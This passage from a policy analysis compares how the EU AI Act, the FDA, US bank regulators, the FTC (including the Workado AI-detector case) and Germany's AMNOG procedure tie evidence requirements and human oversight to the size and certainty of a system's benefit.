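The Act also exempts some older systems. If the seller lawfully puts one copy of the scoring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

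The concession depends on a system's age, regardless of its record. An old tool that nobody has tested can escape duties that a new tool with excellent trial results must meet. The concession also gives sellers a reason not to improve a design, which is unfortunate if the first version produced only a small benefit.

### The hiring tool with a benefit test

Suppose a decision is wrong if the recruiter rejects a suitable applicant or invites an unsuitable one. Suppose also that recruiters alone err in 30% of cases, the scoring tool alone in 27%, and recruiters using the tool in 26%. The gross gain is one percentage point over the tool alone, and the improvement over unaided recruiters is four points. A regulator could attach a benefit test to the existing articles as follows.

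| Article | Requirement for the tool now | Addition under a benefit test |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | High-risk, because it profiles applicants | None, since a proven gain does not make profiling harmless |
| 14 | Competent recruiters who can override the scores | Use only for jobs where the team does better than recruiters did before |
| 15 | A statement of the tool's accuracy | Error rates for recruiters alone and for the team |
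| 72 | Data on the tool's performance | A new comparison after major updates or changes in who applies |

The additions to Articles 15 and 72 would give an employer much more information than the present rules do, but they would be expensive. The seller would need about 2,000 applications in each group to confirm the lead over unaided recruiters, and about 30,600 to confirm the gain over the tool alone, according to the standard formula for comparing two error rates. Someone would also have to interview a random sample of the rejected applicants to find out how many were suitable. Few employers could do this alone, so the seller would have to pool results from its customers, whose jobs and recruiters differ.

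For Article 14, the test narrows the use instead of requiring a second recruiter, since additional review can lower accuracy.

A benefit test must also specify whose benefit counts. If the tool cuts the time per application from ten minutes to three, the employer has a large net gain even if decisions are no better. Applicants get none of that gain, yet they bear the consequences of wrongful rejections. The employer's saving should not justify weaker protection for applicants. In the mammography trial, by contrast, the labour saved could allow a screening programme short of radiologists to see more women.

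### Making people aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, although overseers probably have others.

They argue that the Act puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The seller must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices and has causes the seller doesn't control, such as an overseer's motivation and how the work is organised. For example, the seller of the scoring tool could display a warning beside every score. But if the employer gives each recruiter 300 applications a day and asks for an explanation of each departure from the ranking, most recruiters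 will probably follow the ranking even if they are aware of the bias.

Enforcement is also difficult because, to prove that a recruiter relied too much on a score, an authority has to know what the right decision was, which is unknown in many cases. The Act also does not treat a design that encourages automation bias as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk. More modestly, they propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that compliance keeps up with the evidence.

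Bias is easier to prove across a group of decisions than in a single one. An employer could insert test applications with deliberately wrong scores and compare the recruiters' choices with those of colleagues who saw no scores. The difference would show how much wrong scores influence recruiters, even if nobody could tell which individual choices were biased. An authority could require deployers to run such tests, which would also shift some of the responsibility to the organisation that sets the workload.

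### Whether oversight has to be shown to work

Ben Green goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), arguing that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), these policies often assume that people can do things that the evidence shows they cannot do reliably. The requirement may then give false reassurance about a flawed or controversial algorithm. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and that official is easy to blame when something goes wrong.

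Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval. This is stricter than the proposal by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, in which weak evidence of a gain leads to more oversight, which may accomplish nothing if nobody has shown that the oversight works.

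The evidence Green demands can be fairly simple. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. For yes-or-no decisions:

team error = e − c × e + f × (1 − e)

Review reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. The scoring tool errs in 27% of cases, so recruiters must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If they overturn 20% of the wrong ones and 6% of the right ones, they correct 54 decisions in every 1,000 and introduce errors in 44. The team's error rate is then 26%, as in the example above.

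Suppose the seller improves the tool until it errs in 10% of cases, and the recruiters overturn recommendations at the same rates as before. The required ratio rises to 9, and their review now increases the error rate from 10% to 13.4%. Evidence that oversight works may therefore no longer hold after the system improves.

One reply to Green is that the Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 adds oversight to requirements for data quality, documentation and accuracy, and it is aimed mainly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. *Better together* points out that the Act presents oversight chiefly as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas much of the literature treats it as a way to preserve human autonomy. The Act's aim makes the requirement easier to test, since an authority can measure whether harm has fallen. But the reply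 answers only part of Green's objection, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether actual overseers reduce harm before a system goes into use.

Another fair objection is that few agencies have ever tested how well their officials decide unaided. If Green's standard applied only to algorithms, an agency might have to keep a human procedure that is worse than the algorithm because it lacked proof about the algorithm. Requiring the agency to measure both would avoid this but would cost more.

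Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism and try to define effective oversight. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person spots and overrides bad outputs. In synergy, the person relies on good outputs and corrects bad ones, up to the point of complementarity. The recruiters in the example only just achieve this.

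The framework also separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding on brain scans, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a developer looks for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the program if necessary. A compliance officer may enforce the rules on both. Green's evidence that people fail to catch individual errors is a much weaker objection to the developer's task, which relies on aggregate data. But Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

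The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee writes that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. A reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. A recruiter who sees the score before reading the application would have trouble meeting this standard, so an employer could hide the scores until the recruiter has made a first judgment.

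Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must be allowed and able to act on that judgment in the time available. The person affected must also be able to learn that AI played a role and to challenge the result. These conditions concern authority and fairness, so they would still matter if the system produced a large gain.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that powerful developers pass liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm. Laux and Ruschemeier worry instead that the Act requires too little of deployers on automation bias. Both may be right, since a recruiter can't fix a flawed model, and the company that sold it doesn't control the working conditions, such as long hours, that can contribute to automation bias.

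The committee also favours scaling duties to risk. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants proportionate regulation that targets the uses posing the greatest risks, according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government missed its deadline to respond and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

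### How much testing is proportionate

Evidence about gains and oversight is expensive, so a regulator needs a way to decide how much of it to require. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The Act requires the makers of the most advanced of these models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks. The article appeared in *Science* in February and grew out of workshops held by the Commission's AI Office. Several of its authors work at the Office but write in a personal capacity.

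The three-part EU proportionality test can be applied to the evaluations themselves. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. To judge this, a regulator can consider whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one would be at least as informative. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how far it intrudes on the company's business.

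The tests that survive this comparison form a Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden. To balance the two, the regulator chooses a point on the frontier, taking into account the risk and the company's capacity. The frontier rules out wasteful tests, but it can't determine how much information is enough. Mougan and colleagues accept that this requires a value judgment, and they have no settled way to measure information.

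To limit the burden, they suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to costly ones only when the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in public software. The cheapest of three tests, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the code segments that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but requires several working computer systems. CyberGym covers more flaws of more kinds and gives greater statistical certainty, but appears to be the most expensive.

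The frontier also applies quite well to decision tools. The seller of the scoring tool could test it on past applications, have recruiters judge old applications with and without scores, or run a randomised trial in live hiring. Each step costs more and reveals more about the team of recruiter and tool. A survey asking recruiters whether they like the tool might cost more than testing it on past applications and reveal less about errors, so a regulator would have no reason to require it as proof of accuracy.

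The rule about starting with cheap tests needs a qualification when a tool is meant to assist people. If a model fails an easy version of a task, that is good evidence that it can't do the hard version. But a tool that performs badly alone may still improve a team, as the weaker language model did in Riedl and Weidmann's study. Testing the scoring tool alone therefore can't show whether recruiters do better with it. A small study with recruiters would be a better first step, and a regulator could require a larger one if the range of plausible gains included both a useful improvement and none.

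Repeating the tests would also be a greater burden. The maker of a general-purpose model can test its abilities once for each version, but a team's gain also depends on the users, so a result from one employer may not hold for the next. Mougan and colleagues would take a company's size into account when weighing the burden, which is fair to the company. But an applicant wrongly rejected by a small seller's tool loses as much as one wrongly rejected by a large seller's. If the seller can't afford an informative study, a regulator could instead let it sell the tool only for a few kinds of job until it has enough data.

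## US rules for drug submissions, bank models and advertising claims

Three US rules base the amount of evidence they require on different things. For AI in drug submissions, it depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. For bank models, it depends mainly on how much of the bank's business is at stake. For advertisements, it depends on the claim itself, so the advertising rule is the closest of the three to the proposal by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán.

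### How the FDA would rate a model's risk

Drug companies use AI to produce some of the evidence they send to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example to predict how a drug behaves in the body. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft of recommendations for such uses. It does not cover AI for discovering drugs or for office work such as drafting a submission. A company would go through seven steps:

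1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and the other evidence that will count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, based on the severity and probability of harm. The company has to rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so having a doctor check the output can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

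The FDA's main example is an experimental drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values, and to send low-risk participants home. Influence is high because the model's prediction alone determines who goes home. Consequence is high because someone who has the reaction at home may not get proper treatment. Together these make the model risk high, so the FDA may ask for everything on its list about the model's design, training data and testing. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little.

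The model's benefit, fewer nights in hospital, does not affect this rating. It would also be hard to express as a gain in accuracy. The old practice never sent anyone home to have a dangerous reaction, so the model can only do worse on missed reactions. A regulator who wanted to scale duties to the benefit would first have to decide how many unnecessary hospital nights are as bad as one missed reaction. The FDA considers benefits later, when it weighs them against the drug's risks.

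If anything, when the consequences are the same, the rating tends to require more evidence for the more useful model, because a model that improves decisions a lot usually has a good deal of influence over them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, by contrast, would ask more of the less useful model.

### Checks that lower a model's influence

The company in the example could lower the model's influence by adding evidence. It might keep every participant for six hours, repeat the blood tests and have a doctor decide using both the results and the model's prediction. The consequence would still be high, but the model risk could fall to medium.

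The FDA gives that rating to its other example, in which an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low.

That seems generous. Suppose the AI overlooks a fault that leaves 1% of the vials underfilled. A random sample of 50 vials would include no underfilled ones about 60% of the time. If the fault affected 20% of the vials, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a wrong setting on the filling machine, but it often misses occasional mistakes, and for those the AI still effectively decides which vials leave the factory.

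A doctor's approval can be an even weaker check. If the doctor sees the label "low risk" and nearly always agrees, the model has about as much influence as before, whatever the company writes in its submission. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that companies evaluate the human-AI team, and not just the model, whenever a person is involved. But it doesn't ask how the doctor performs without the model, so the results could show whether the team does better than the model but not whether it does better than the doctor alone.

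In step 7, a company whose evidence is too weak for the risk can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add data, set up controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the proposed use. Some of these options resemble the narrower scope and stronger oversight that Ferrario, Facchini and Durán recommend for fragile gains. But the FDA's options address a lack of evidence, so a thoroughly tested model could pass even if its gain is tiny. For models that stay in use, as in a factory, the FDA also recommends continued monitoring, and retesting after changes that affect performance. The amount of retesting depends on the model risk.

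The guidance is not final. Drug Discovery News lists it as pending in a 2026 timeline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The FDA has lost its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. Their departures have made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Even a final version would not be binding, so companies could take another approach that satisfied the law.

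### Bank models and materiality

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and look for money laundering. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on such models, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models.

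A model's inherent risk depends on factors such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio concerned. A model whose purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk is generally riskier than one that does neither. The bank judges the model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of its materiality.

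Suppose a bank tries out a program that advises loan officers on $5 million of loans for electric bicycles. The bank may well consider the program immaterial. It then need only identify the program as a model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. If the bank later extends the program to $20 billion of mortgages, much more rigorous oversight is appropriate, even if the program is no less accurate and its gain per decision is the same. This oversight includes "effective challenge", which is critical examination by experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed.

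Bank regulators expect exposure to be greater for models that have a large effect on the business, such as a program that helps loan officers avoid many bad loans. As with the FDA's draft, a system with a large gain is likely to face more scrutiny.

This measure gives little weight to borrowers, because the size of a portfolio mainly reflects what the bank could lose. People whom a bank wrongly turns down have to rely on other laws for protection, such as those against discrimination in lending.

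SR 26-2 comes closest to the rule about fragile gains in its advice on models that a bank has not yet validated. Banks usually validate a model, meaning they test whether it performs as expected, before they first use it. If an urgent business need makes this impossible, the Federal Reserve recommends paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the relevant people about them, and considering controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank doesn't yet know whether there is a gain or how large it is, so it makes sense to rely on the model less and watch it more. But the bank can lift these controls once it has done the tests, even if the gain turns out to be real but small.

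### What SR 26-2 leaves to the banks

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. A bank is supposed to choose suitable controls for these systems under its own risk management policies.

The regulators have a reasonable case for waiting. The methods in the guidance suit models that produce numerical estimates. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but it has no equally simple way to check a chatbot's summary of a loan application. Detailed advice might also be out of date within a year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds, before they decide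 what to do next.

But the exclusion doesn't fit well with the rest of the guidance. Inherent risk increases with complexity, and few models are more complex than a large language model. A bank that replaced a statistical credit model with a language model would have a footnote to consult instead of several pages of advice. The regulators could have applied independent challenge, monitoring and limits on use before validation to both kinds of model, since these would be useful for either, and left the detailed methods for later. The proposal to scale duties to gains would place the heaviest duties on the least tested systems, but SR 26-2 gives banks the least specific advice about those systems.

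The guidance isn't enforceable for other models either. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

This leniency is partly a reaction to the previous guidance. According to Orrick, that guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the regulators intended, especially for community banks, and banks had spent heavily on regular validation and documentation. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, compared with $1 billion before. Banks also have their own reason to test models, since they lose money when the models fail.

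However, a manager who is in a hurry to use a program has an interest in calling it immaterial, and supervisors will not object merely because the bank skipped the tests. By the time bad practice is clearly unsafe, the bank may already have suffered losses. If those losses are large enough to make the bank fail, people other than its owners will also lose money. Regulators are stricter about trading models, which are subject to binding capital rules.

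The new guidance no longer discusses override analysis in detail, an omission that matters particularly for human-AI teams. In override analysis, a bank examines the cases where its staff overruled a model. A bank needs this information to find out whether its loan officers correct the model's mistakes or add their own. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. Without records of overrides, a bank can't tell whether their doubts apply to its own staff.

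### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, starts from what a seller tells its customers. Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn product would anaesthetise nerves in the skin. The FTC held in 1972 that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert explains. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim is true, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a legal commentary on the case.

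The FTC (1984) set out its reasoning in a policy statement. An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has evidence for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. If an advertisement promises a certain kind of support, for example with the words "tests prove", the seller must have that support. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on what are known as the Pfizer factors:

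- what kind of claim it is;
- what kind of product it describes;
- how much harm a false claim would do;
- how much good a true claim would do;
- how expensive the evidence would be to produce;
- how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable.

The FTC gives no formula for combining them, but a simple calculation shows how three of them could fit together. Suppose a true claim brings a benefit *B*, a false claim does harm *H*, and the claim has a probability *p* of being true. On average, the advertisement does more good than harm if:

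p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

If the harm is three times the benefit, the claim must be more than 75% likely to be true. Suppose it is 80% likely, with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 300. Advertising without further tests has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. A conclusive test would raise this to 80, before subtracting the cost of the test, because the seller would drop a false claim. The test is therefore worth requiring if it costs less than 60, even though the claim has passed the 75% threshold.

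In this calculation, a larger benefit lowers the certainty a seller needs, the same direction as in the proposal by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán. But customers also rely more on a bigger promise, so a claim that would bring a larger benefit if true will often do more harm if false.

The cost factor creates a problem for small gains because they are expensive to verify. A seller could argue that the cost of proving that dermatologists using the program do slightly better than the program alone justifies weaker evidence. A better solution is to advertise only their lead over unaided dermatologists, if that lead is larger and so cheaper to prove.

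A seller must have evidence for a claim before advertising it, whereas accelerated drug approval allows some of the proof to come later. The FTC may still consider evidence gathered later when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was and how broad an order should be.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not tested the underlying model for its customers' purposes. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' tests on academic text but promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had reported online that their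 best result on non-academic text was 74.5%.

A different figure, 53%, got more attention. The FTC's press release gave it as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* reports that an FTC official, Chris Mufarrige, compared it to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model recognised as AI-written. A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, while the model probably flagged far fewer. If half of the test texts were AI-written and the earlier figure comes from the same test, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written ones.

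Even so, the gap between the advertised and actual performance matters to anyone who acts on the results. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written. At the estimated rates, the detector would flag 53 AI-written articles and 38 human ones, so about 42% of the flagged articles would be human-written. If it were right 98.3% of the time for both kinds of text, it would flag 98 AI-written articles and 15 human ones, and that share would fall to about 13%.

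The FTC did not go through the Pfizer factors in its complaint, but they strongly support requiring good evidence. The claim was precise, and a figure like 98.3% suggests that someone measured it on the kind of text that customers submit. Many users would also find the product hard to check, since an editor uses a detector because it is unclear who wrote an article. A wrong result could lead to a student being accused of cheating or a journalist losing a commission. Mufarrige adds that misleading claims about AI make it harder for honest companies to reach customers.

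A true claim would have had benefits, because an accurate detector is useful to anyone who needs human writing. That would be a reason to accept less than perfect proof if proof were expensive, but this claim was cheap to test. About 640 texts of known origin are enough to measure an accuracy of 98.3% to within one percentage point. Workado could have learned that its figure didn't apply to everyday writing by reading the students' other results. Experts would surely expect a seller to test a detector on the type of text it is for. Claims about human-AI teams cost much more to prove, because people have to make all the decisions in the test.

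Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, prohibits it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Workado must keep the test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses. It also needs sufficient and timely evidence each time it repeats a claim, so a test of an old version may not support a claim about a new one. This is a sensible way to handle fragile gains because the seller must withdraw a claim when the evidence no longer supports it.

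The order is otherwise mild. It imposes no fine and lets Workado keep selling the detector. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC replied that the ban on unsubstantiated claims was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a further duty to post a statement of the evidence online, but the final order doesn't include that duty. Customers therefore have no easy way to examine the evidence. Enforcement was also slow, as the final order came fourteen months after the advertisements stopped.

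### If the gain doubled

One way to compare the three rules is to suppose that a system's gain doubles and nothing else changes.

| Rule | What determines the evidence required | Effect of a doubled gain | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Model influence and decision consequence | None directly | Not final and not binding |
| SR 26-2 | Materiality and inherent risk | None, unless the effect on the business grows | Not enforceable in itself |
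| FTC doctrine | The claim and the Pfizer factors | The seller needs evidence for the larger gain if it advertises it | Binding on advertisers |

Only the FTC starts from the claimed benefit, but its doctrine determines what a seller may say and has no effect on how customers use the product. A seller that truthfully advertises a tiny gain has no duty under it to limit the product's use or monitor the results. Workado can avoid the question of accuracy by describing its detector as a guide to better writing. The order already requires it to tell customers roughly that.

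The doctrine also doesn't apply when nobody makes a claim to a customer. It requires no evidence from a hospital that develops a program for its own dermatologists or from a bank that builds its own credit model. The FDA's and the Federal Reserve's ratings don't depend on advertising, so they can cover in-house systems.

Even a well-supported advertisement may omit what a regulator most needs to know, which is how well the program does by itself. A seller can truthfully advertise that its program helps dermatologists make fewer mistakes, even if the program alone would make fewer still. A good study of dermatologists with and without the program would be a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC would have grounds to ask about the program's own error rate only if customers could reasonably take the advertisement to mean that dermatologists using the program do better than the program alone.

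## German drug assessment by extent and certainty of benefit

Under AMNOG, a German law in force since 2011, a public committee rather than the manufacturer chooses the existing treatment that a new drug is compared with. The committee then grades the drug's added benefit by size and certainty, and the grade influences the price. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán want regulators to consider nearly the same two properties, although in Germany a low grade leads to a lower price rather than stricter duties.

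### From the dossier to the price

A drug already has approval when it enters this procedure, so doctors can prescribe it from the start. By the day of launch, the company submits a dossier to the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), the main decision-making body in German health care. According to *General Methods* (2025) from IQWiG, an independent scientific institute, the dossier has to cover the approved uses, the drug's benefit, its added benefit over the comparator, the number of patients who could benefit, the cost to insurers and the conditions for proper use. The committee can pass the dossier to IQWiG, and the assessment takes three months. Companies and experts then comment, and the committee decides after another three months. It can overrule the institute, as *Shaping a suitable EU HTA dossier template* points out.

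The association of health insurance funds and the company then have six months to agree on a price. If they can't agree, an arbitration board sets it. G-BA's *The benefit assessment of medicinal products* explains that the company's own price applies for the first six months after launch and the negotiated price from the seventh month, retroactively if necessary. A drug with no added benefit can stay on the market, but a year's treatment must not cost more than the comparator.

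A lower price reduces the cost of using a product, so more of the gain is left, whereas extra duties can eliminate a small net gain.

### Extent and certainty

The committee can rate the extent of an added benefit as major, considerable, minor or not quantifiable. It can also find that the company has not proved any added benefit, or that the drug is worse than the comparator. According to *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation*, "not quantifiable" means a plausible benefit of unknown size, which could turn out to be minor or major.

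Certainty has three levels, which depend mainly on the number of studies and how well their design protects against bias.

| Studies with a statistically significant result | Usual certainty |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials with a low risk of bias, pooled | Proof |
| One such trial, or several with a high risk of bias | Indication |
| One randomised trial with a high risk of bias, or several non-randomised comparisons | Hint |
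| One non-randomised comparison | None |

In exceptional cases, a single trial can count as proof if it has about 1,000 patients in each group and ten centres, a p-value below 0.001, and consistent results across the centres.

A decision combines the two scales. In July 2025, for example, the committee found a "hint for a minor additional benefit" when patients with a certain type of lung cancer took lazertinib with amivantamab instead of osimertinib (G-BA, 2025).

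### One number for size and precision

For yes-or-no outcomes, IQWiG bases the extent on the relative risk, which is the risk with the new drug divided by the risk with the comparator. A relative risk of 0.80 for mortality means 20% fewer deaths. IQWiG checks whether the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, rather than the estimate itself, falls below a threshold. The upper end is roughly the least favourable value that still fits the data.

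| Grade | Deaths from any cause | Serious symptoms or side effects, quality of life | Less serious symptoms or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.85 | 0.75 | Not available |
| Considerable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Minor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

For "major" in the middle column, the event must also affect at least 5% of patients in one of the groups.

Suppose a trial finds a relative risk of death of 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.94. The benefit is graded as considerable because the upper limit is between 0.85 and 0.95. With the same estimate, a smaller trial would have a wider interval and a larger trial a narrower one, so the grade could change.

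| Trial | Relative risk | 95% interval | Grade for mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.94 | Considerable |
| 70% as many patients | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.97 | Minor |
| Half as many patients | 0.80 | 0.64 to 1.01 | No proven benefit |
| Ten times as many patients | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 | Major |
| Original precision, larger effect | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.82 | Major |

A company can therefore improve its grade with a better drug or a bigger trial. A bigger trial helps only up to a point, because the upper confidence limit moves towards the true relative risk and rarely falls below it. A drug with a true relative risk of 0.90 has almost no chance of a "major" grade for mortality, however many patients the company recruits.

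The assessment also depends on the outcome. With the original interval, the benefit would be considerable for deaths, minor for serious symptoms, and not proven for mild symptoms.

IQWiG set the thresholds by starting from the effects it wanted the grades to represent. For a major effect on mortality, it chose a halving of deaths. It then assumed two trials, each just large enough to have a 90% chance of showing that such a drug works, and calculated the threshold that their pooled result would also have a 90% chance of passing. This threshold was about 0.85, and it remains in the methods paper of December 2025.

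IQWiG later checked the thresholds against 1,747 graded outcomes from its own assessments. Among the "major" results for mortality, the median relative risk was 0.54, and more than half showed a smaller effect than the intended 0.50 (*Ausmaßbestimmung in Dossierbewertungen*, 2024). Most results with lower grades met or exceeded expectations. The thresholds therefore sort effects fairly well but are slightly lenient for the "major" grade. They may be more lenient than the median suggests, because results that pass a strict threshold tend to overstate the true effect.

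Anything that widens the interval can lower the grade, including the choice of statistical method. IQWiG adopted Bayesian methods for pooling very few studies even though *IQWiG methods 8.0* (2025), a presentation by the drug assessment special interest group HTA ESIG, had warned at the proposal stage that they could reduce statistical power and lower grades.

The last step, combining the grades for separate outcomes, is less exact. A drug may reduce deaths but cause more side effects, and IQWiG has found no formula for combining the grades in such cases. It proposes an overall grade and gives its reasons.

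### How often each grade occurs and what it is worth

The drug commission of the German medical profession (AkdÄ) counted the committee's decisions from 2011 to 2025. The table uses the 1,194 procedures for which AkdÄ's *Frühe Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln* (2026) gives a result.

| Result | Procedures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 19 | 2% |
| Considerable | 185 | 15% |
| Minor | 182 | 15% |
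| Not quantifiable | 218 | 18% |
| Added benefit not proven | 569 | 48% |
| Less benefit than the comparator | 6 | 1% |
| Accepted as proven for reserve antibiotics | 15 | 1% |

These figures overstate how well the drugs did, because the commission counted only the best grade when the committee graded several groups of patients separately. The drug industry's association, vfa, counts the best grade each drug has ever received, and reports in *AMNOG in 10 Zahlen* (2025) that 57% have proved an added benefit. It describes the other 43% as just as good as the comparator. This is a misreading, because a drug can fail to prove an added benefit when the company has no usable data, and then nobody knows whether it is as good.

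Drugs with better grades tend to have higher negotiated prices. In *Predictors of negotiated prices for new drugs in Germany*, Gandjour, Schüßler and colleagues (2020) analysed 106 drugs and found that each step up in extent of benefit was associated with a 23% higher price. When they also accounted for certainty, the increase was 38% for each step in extent and 13% for each step in certainty. Negotiators therefore seem to consider both, but give more weight to extent.

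A new drug also costs about 7% more if its comparator costs 10% more. This helps explain how a drug with no proven benefit can still be expensive, since an expensive comparator raises the cap on its price. WIdO (2025), a research institute of the health insurers, also blames the strategies companies use to get around the procedure.

A savings bill could further weaken the link between price and benefit. It would add a discount on patented drugs that depends on the growth of insurers' spending and income, regardless of the drug's grade. Parliament was still debating the bill in June 2026 (Witte and Naumann, 2026, *DAK AMNOG-Kurzreport 2026 II*).

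### When the committee grades a drug again

The committee can put an expiry date on a decision if it expects better data. The company then submits a new dossier, and the committee grades the drug again. It can also reassess drugs for other reasons.

*Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors* compares first and later grades for 20 cancer drugs in 33 uses. It doesn't separate reassessments of expired decisions from other reassessments. The share with no added benefit fell from 52% to 46%, and the share with a considerable benefit rose from 21% to 27%, but each change amounts to only two uses. In *Updated analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors*, the share with a considerable benefit was lower, at 19%, and the share with no added benefit was higher, at 50%. It isn't possible to tell from these shares how many individual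 drugs changed grade, but there is no sign in them that later evidence steadily improves the grades.

### Who chooses the comparator

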